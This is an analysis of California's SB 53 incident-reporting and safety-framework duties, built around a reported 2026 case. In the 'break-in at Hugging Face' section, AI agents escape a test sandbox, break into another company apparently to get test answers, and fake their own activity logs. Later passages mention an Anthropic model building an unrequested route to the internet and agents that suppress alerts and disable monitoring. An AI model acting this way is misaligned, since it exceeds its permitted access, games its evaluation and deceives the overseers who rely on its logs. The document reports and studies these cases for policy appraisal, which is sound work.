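SB 53's incident-reporting duty is a good rule to try this method on, because the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looked like a test of it. The responsible officials concluded that the law did not require the attack to be reported to the state, though a casual reader might expect a law on AI safety incidents to require that.

### What companies must report, and to whom

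The full text of the law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
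3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. Lawmakers amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill.

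A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

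Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Hugging Face could therefore have filed a report as the victim, but the office would not have had to review it.

The public sees very little of this. The legislature exempted incident reports from California's public records law because it found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The yearly summaries, which start in January 2027, will be anonymised.

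### The chain from an incident to less harm

Written out as a theory of change, the legislature's hope that timely reports would help the government respond to danger has five links.

| Link | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to discovery | The developer notices what its model has done | Weak monitoring; a model that tampers with its own logs |
| Discovery to report | The definition covers the incident, and the company's lawyers agree that it does | A narrow definition; a narrow reading of it |
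| Report to understanding | An official can tell from the report what went wrong | A four-item form; no technical staff; no power to ask for more |
| Understanding to action | Somebody warns other companies, investigates or orders a change | No authority to act; an office that only files reports |
| Action to less harm | The action prevents a similar or worse incident | A different flaw next time; a developer outside the state's reach |

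The rival theory is that companies read the definition narrowly, report nothing and carry on as before, while the state believes it would hear about anything serious. Both theories predict no reports in a year without serious incidents.

Because the reports are confidential, publicity can do little to make companies more careful. A company might still take more care because it dislikes the thought of reporting itself, but only over the kinds of incident it would have to report.

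### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined them to an environment with no direct internet access. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

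The research nonprofit METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents came across a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, Pho reports in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody has reported any injuries.

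Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and it announced its own part in the incident on 21 July. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

On 10 August a committee of the California Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

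Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In February a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking a part of the law other than the incident-reporting duty when it released a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the first three categories, as nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth is harder because faking activity logs looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exemption when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the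 safeguards off encourages a model to get around controls of every kind.

Snow's better argument rests on the remaining condition, that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An official could reasonably conclude that a cyberattack on one company to get test answers did not show a greater risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Someone else could reasonably conclude that it did, because hundreds of agents carried out the attack without human direction, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. METR published its findings later in August, after Snow had testified, so the evidence about the logs may have looked different at the hearing.

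This much room for argument weakens the duty in practice because the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that an incident does not qualify, the office may never learn of it.

### What an appraiser should make of it

Critics of the law can point out that the mechanism failed in the most obvious sense, since a large developer lost control of its agents, the agents attacked another company, and the duty did not require anyone to tell the state. But that does not show that OpenAI broke the law or that companies ignore it. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one anyway.

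Suppose an appraiser starts with a 30% estimate that the duty makes companies disclose what it covers, and gives a 25% chance that the break-in was legally reportable. As before, the appraiser assumes that companies report 80% of reportable incidents if the duty works and 20% if it doesn't. If OpenAI filed nothing, the 30% estimate falls only to about 27%.

The evidence is much stronger against a different claim, that the state will learn of serious losses of control through the duty. Suppose the chance of a report on a break-in like this is 90% if that claim is true and 10% if it is false. The absence of a report then lowers a 30% estimate that the claim is true to about 5%. An appraiser who doesn't separate the two claims could use the same incident to defend the law or to condemn it.

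That suggests the duty worked as written but lawmakers wrote it too narrowly. The amendment record supports this, as do other incidents that came to light afterwards. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those either.

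The wording also fits poorly with the legislature's stated purpose. The findings refer to emerging risks, but most of the definition applies only after an injury. A model that escapes from its test environment without deceiving or hurting anyone falls outside all four categories.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. Wiener is running for Congress and has an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake, and nobody can test his claim because SB 1047 never took effect. Zoe Lofgren had no regrets about opposing that bill.

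A wider definition would not have helped OpenAI discover the attack, which it learned about from the victim, and the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. In this case, a report might also have given the state little new information. Even if OpenAI discovered its role only on 21 July, the report would have been due by 5 August, when the attack was already public. A wider duty would have been more useful for the German website incident, which did not become public until September. The appraiser should therefore give more weight to incidents that get little publicity than to the well-known July attack.

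The office's defence has some force too. If every phishing email at an AI company were reportable, officials would struggle to find the reports that mattered. But the law could exclude those emails without waiting for an injury before requiring a report. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that in September OpenAI told 100 outside organisations about incidents involving its models. OpenAI sent the notices where a model had got past somebody else's security controls, might have impaired an online service, or had otherwise harmed a third party's website or service. A similar legal definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and leave out the phishing email, and OpenAI has already shown that it can apply such a test.

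One clear example is enough to show that a type of incident falls outside the reporting duty, because finding a gap in a definition doesn't require a comparison group. Someone who puts outcomes first would correctly add that a single incident is not evidence of whether SB 53 reduces harm.

### What each standard would have concluded, and when

| Date | What an appraiser could know | Mechanism standard | Outcome-first standard |
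|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The bill's text and the amendment that narrowed it | Ask for a wider definition before passing the duty | Do not pass it, since nobody has shown that it reduces harm |
| April 2026 | A researcher had challenged an early Anthropic model to break out of an isolated system, and it had done so | A dry run on similar cases exposes the gap | Unchanged |
| 10 August 2026 | Snow's testimony | The duty fails at the second link, so amend it | Unchanged |

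A *dry run* means inventing plausible incidents and checking whether the definition covers them. According to KQED, the Anthropic model went further than the researcher had asked and built a route to the wider internet. An appraiser could have asked in April whether a developer would have to report a model that did the same thing without being asked. No report would have been due unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk, or somebody had been hurt. A dry run takes an afternoon and needs no access to a company's records.

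That is partly hindsight. Few people were running such checks in April, and an appraiser who confirmed only that the portal worked and the instructions were clear would have wrongly judged the duty sound until July. People who favor the outcome-first standard expect this kind of mistake. The mechanism standard did better only for someone who had written down the links in the mechanism and looked for ways they could fail.

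Under the outcome-first standard, California would have rejected the duty in 2025. The state would have been no worse off in July 2026, because the duty required no report of the break-in. But the standard doesn't involve examining the definition, so even a well-drafted duty would have been rejected for lack of outcome evidence. The standard also gives legislators no guidance on what to change, and the law would probably have changed several times before any such evidence arrived.

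### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also reports one expert's view that the request could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find the new safeguards harder to afford. OpenAI had said its own safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

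OpenAI's request is modest evidence about SB 53, since a company that knows its own testing well is in effect admitting that the law leaves out much of what happens before a model's release. It is weaker evidence that the proposed rules would work, since OpenAI could benefit from them commercially and had a reputation to repair. The proposal does address the right step, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and a monitoring duty would deal with that problem before any change to the definition of an incident.

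### The attorney general turns to older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the investigation runs alongside broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. In Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico story, the list of laws Bonta had in mind for the wider industry covers consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, but not SB 53.

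California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes on its front page, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition statute covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another statute could in principle support a claim under it. But the state didn't need the incident-reporting duty to bring the case.

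Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. The state is seeking court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

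According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, at most about a third of the incidents the company knew about were public. Neither voluntary disclosure nor SB 53 had made the rest public. The figure came out because a state official had the power to demand answers.

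If a wider duty covered all 80 incidents and each of seven large developers had that many in a year, the Office of Emergency Services would receive about 560 reports, or roughly 11 a week. A small team with the right skills could handle that many, but with only a four-item form it could not tell a harmless escape from a serious one. Even METR, with OpenAI's cooperation, looked at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

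A second allegation comes closer to meeting the existing definition. Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this by deception in ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations would not apply, and the only remaining question would be catastrophic risk. An appraiser with access to the office's files should look for that report first.

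SB 53's protection for safety staff who report certain dangers is another possible source of information. The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with authority over the matter. It does not list outside evaluators, so staff who want the protection have to take their concerns to one of the listed recipients. Duball reports that in the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, and that one of the three employees said they had been the company's contact for METR. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information.

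### New proposals in Sacramento and Washington

On 18 November the Governor of California published recommendations that go well beyond repairing the reporting duty. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them write their own. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, and two recently signed laws on AI auditors provide some of the groundwork for this. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for containing or shutting down a model. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

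The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which three months earlier had defended the narrow scope of SB 53. Each proposal addresses a different weakness. Wider reporting deals with the definition, independent testing might catch what a company's own monitoring misses, and a shutdown power would let officials act on a report. But the shutdown power would not have helped in July unless somebody had noticed the escape in time. Of the three changes, earlier detection would probably have helped Hugging Face most.

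Outside California, the response consisted mostly of demands for information. House committee members and senators could ask OpenAI for records, but Mission Local reported in September that congressional requests had had little effect. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members unveiled a bill that would let the federal government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, Senator Josh Hawley argued for making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. A nonprofit had sued OpenAI the day before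 under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### The European complaint

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported his remarks in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). If Benifei is right, a regulator with a much broader law than California's was no better informed, which would suggest that a wider definition is not enough. However, Benifei sits in the Parliament and may not know everything that companies tell the AI Office. The timing was also unusual, since OpenAI announced the break-in twelve days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

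## What published safety frameworks and regulators' first inquiries show

California's incident-reporting duty was publicly tested within seven months. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework hasn't been tested yet, so anyone assessing it has to rely on researchers' scores of what companies publish and on regulators' first questions. The table shows how well this evidence supports each link.

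| Link | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish the documents | Anyone can read them | Strong, but many predate the rules |
| The documents are adequate | Outside scoring of the text | Moderate, and mostly unfavorable |
| Companies keep their commitments | Public disclosures and a few visible lapses | Weak |
| Commitments change release decisions | No documented case under these rules | None |
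| The regulator can check | Formal questions from the EU; no routine checks under SB 53 | Early in the EU, none in California |

Most of the scoring covers the period before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence that the law works.

### Publishing the documents

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before American law required it. Around a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish them. Twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six others that had made the promise, including the French developer Mistral, had not published a framework.

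In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If SB 53 prompted the new framework, the law's first visible effect at Anthropic was a second, less comprehensive framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit focused on reducing large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks, either new or updated, as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws helped, but the companies' models also became much more capable over the same months, which gave them another reason to write more about risk.

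Disclosure in general had been getting worse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored developers on what they reveal about their models. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image generator company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest in the index's history. Stanford HAI's longer article of the same title concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives.

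The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, so the index doesn't measure the effects of SB 53. Later editions could help test them. If the law affects disclosure, covered companies should disclose more about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 requires, without a matching rise in disclosures about environmental impact, which it doesn't require.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many have provided only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The duty began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce it. Publishing a summary is among the easiest things a rule can require of a company, so weak compliance here is a poor sign for harder duties that nobody checks.

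### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the research nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Researchers assigned the scores and their colleagues reviewed them. The team also published the passages and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

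Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, so low scores were likely. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, which suggests that most companies could do considerably better using practices that already exist.

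The frameworks' wording matters more than their total scores. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, so one company's lapse could loosen another's standard. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven score zero on internal audit.

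Under the release theory, the framework duty changes launches. Testing this requires a commitment that a company could visibly break. A promise to consider something doesn't qualify, because nobody can prove that a company failed to consider it. If most frameworks are this loose, the theory has had a fair test at very few companies.

These scores measure only what companies have written down. A company could set its danger thresholds far too high and still score well for having them, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, while another might have good internal practices that it never documented. SaferAI also isn't wholly detached. Co-author Siméon Campos led the earlier proposal that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Readers can use the published quotations to check for favoritism.

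Rankings depend on what a researcher counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. An appraiser should therefore use the quoted passages and mostly ignore the rankings.

Because SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed, an appraiser could compare these scores with later ones, such as its July 2026 update. Companies too small for SB 53's heavier duties would provide a rough comparison group. If the covered companies' frameworks improved and the others' didn't, that would be some causal evidence that the law improved the documents, but not that it reduced harm. European rules would complicate the comparison, since they apply to many of the same companies.

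The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, addresses one of these gaps. Signatories must define who oversees, owns and monitors risk, and who provides assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist that an inspector could use to find out whether a named person can stop a launch. This is much easier to establish than whether a company takes safety seriously.

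### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

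The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reasons not to explain how. The scores therefore reflect only what companies chose to disclose, and they don't distinguish broken commitments from those kept without disclosure. This was hard to avoid because the White House created no way to monitor the commitments.

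Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report within months on what they had done and whether they had acted differently than they otherwise would have. The second part requires a counterfactual, which is rare in this field. The commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and SB 53 now covers some of them for the largest developers.

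xAI provides a clearer case of a promise not kept. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that reports test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published the following month, had no such thresholds. The paperwork theory, in which companies adjust their frameworks to fit their launches, predicts exactly this. But SB 53 was not yet in force, so the case shows how one company behaved without it.

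The Future of Life Institute's index covers the first five months of the law. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some panel members have strong views on regulation. One of them, David Krueger, co-wrote the critique of evidence-based AI policy with Casper.

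The most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic published its revised policy in February 2026, a month after SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework.

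If the frameworks are only paperwork, companies would be expected to edit awkward promises before they have to keep them. But nobody bothers to rewrite a pledge that could never bind them, so the changes also suggest that companies take the documents seriously. Suppose an appraiser gives such a retreat a 40% chance if the framework duty works and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Observing one retreat then lowers a 30% estimate that the duty works to about 18%. The four retreats should count as roughly one observation, since a company that ties its promise to its rivals' behavior is partly following them.

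The law can't be the only cause, because Stelling and colleagues found commitments weakening before it took effect. But it could weaken them further, because it fines companies for breaking their commitments without setting a minimum for what they must commit to, which gives their lawyers a reason to promise less.

News coverage of the index adds no evidence because it repeats the same finding. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the report as showing that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement, which is a fair summary of the politics.

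| Scoring | Evidence ends | Companies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | 16 | Conduct that companies disclosed |
| Wan and colleagues | Before October 2025 | 13 | Amount of disclosure |
| Stelling and colleagues | 2025 | 12 | Text of frameworks |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 9 | Text, disclosed conduct and models' scores on safety tests |

None of these four unfavorable reports measures the effect of a rule. They also overlap, so they amount to fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House scoring and the transparency index.

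SB 53 took effect between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Over that period, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. These changes are no sign of overall improvement, but they are a poor test of the law because the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions.

Scorecards for the laws themselves also leave out outcomes. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare AI policy in eight jurisdictions in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They state that they assess what each government provides on paper and do not estimate enforcement or outcomes.

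### Whether any launch changed

No study above documents a company delaying or restricting a launch because of SB 53 or the AI Act. This is weak evidence against the rules, because none of the researchers had the access needed to find such a case.

Governments did change launches in 2026, by other means. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

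These cases count against the view that competition is too strong for any government to affect a release. They don't support the framework duty, because it relies on a company's own published commitments, not a direct order. They also make appraisal harder, because a delay in 2026 may have resulted from a call by the US government.

Company decisions based on safety tests have a further weakness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evaluation Differential* that models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

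### The EU's first questions

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

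Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators get, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

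The question about outside recommendations is the most useful one for an appraiser. An answer might show that a company changed something because an evaluator found a problem, a link for which there is no evidence at present. But a request is only an output of the regulator. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

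The Commission has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic additional questions about how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal probes could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

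Within three months the EU went from a general questionnaire to specific follow-up questions, and its powers to demand answers come from the AI Act. California has no similar sequence under SB 53. Its attorney general also demanded answers from OpenAI, but sued under older laws.

It is less clear how much the AI Office can do with what it learns. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents in which AI agents break into other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office is also small, with 140 staff before its powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

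Companies' answers are also self-reported. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used. The Commission already has a legal route to inspect models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers how providers must give the Commission access to their models and how it appoints independent experts. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. The next evidence to look for is a case where the Commission's tests of a model disagreed with the company's.

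### The verification gap in SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but assigns no one to check routinely that they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this criticism in a paper opposing SB 53 as a federal standard. The group argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state will probably catch only fairly egregious violations.

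The group's other main complaint is that the law sets no minimum. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. However, the law does require a company that materially changes its framework to publish its justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had complained that outsiders couldn't distinguish sensible revisions from retreats when companies gave no reasons. An appraiser can now collect these justifications and compare them with the launch calendar. They are probably the most useful new documents that the framework duty creates.

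*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, an article from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes the opposing case. It argues that writing standards for dangerous AI behavior into law would be premature because nobody yet agrees on them, while requiring disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and gives legislators information for better rules later. The article appeared soon after the governor signed the law, too early to support the title's claim that the law works.

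The article also describes how the law could fail. Large developers must summarise their internal risk assessments every quarter even when nothing has changed, and the reports could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless officials analyse them and share what they learn. The two groups disagree about regulation but would look for much the same evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants someone to check the reports, and the Reason Foundation's defence holds only if someone learns from them. Neither offers evidence that anyone is doing either, and the reports are confidential.

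The narrow approach is most convincing for the standards and less so for verification. The median score was 18% and disagreement about thresholds was wide, so a legislature that wrote good practice into law in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong standards. But a state can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding which tests are best, and that check would also improve the information the Reason Foundation values.

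### Audits

Legislators have started to fill this gap. Illinois's yearly outside audits begin in 2028, and California has adopted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. All are too recent to have produced findings about a frontier developer.

In December 2026 Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under an accord they signed with President Trump. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are set. The accord is voluntary, like the White House's 2023 commitments, but it adds auditors, whose reports would at least be a way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

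An audit would be most useful for checking whether companies keep their commitments. An auditor could apply the earlier hoop test by checking whether staff finished the promised tests before a launch. If they hadn't, that would count heavily against the framework duty. Published scorecards can't provide evidence that strong, because the people who compile them can't see the test logs.

The result will depend on who does the audit and what they are allowed to see. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could commit to outside audits and then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial, governance or commercial ties to them. An appraiser should ask this too, and also whether the auditor could read internal emails or saw only documents the company selected.

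The wording of the frameworks will also limit auditors. They can check whether a developer kept a promise to finish a test before launch, but can hardly check whether it kept a promise to consider pausing. Illinois's large developers have until January 2028 to write the frameworks that state law requires, and the prospect of an audit gives them another reason to keep their promises vague.

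## How often a visible mechanism fails to bring the result

Suppose outside auditors confirm that every large developer ran the tests its framework promised, and an appraiser finds that two launches changed because of the results. Under the mechanism standard, the legislature would keep the framework duty. Nobody yet knows how often such decisions about frontier AI rules would be mistakes, but researchers in medicine, road safety and education have often seen a mechanism work and then measured the outcome.

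Four of these cases are described in detail below. They became well known partly because their results surprised people, so they are better evidence of how a mechanism can fail to bring the result than of how often that happens.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the right symptom

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it was reasonable to think that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

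The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and used a heart monitor to check whether the extra beats subsided. They then randomly assigned only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats had subsided to a drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already passed a test of the mechanism.

*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) puts the final count at 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of the third drug ended early in 1992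 because more of the patients taking it died.

An appraiser who looked only at the heart monitors would have approved all three drugs.

### Checklists that nearly every hospital reported using

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to improve communication and make care more consistent, as part of a World Health Organization programme. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compares 3,733 patients who had surgery before the change with 3,955 who had it after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks.

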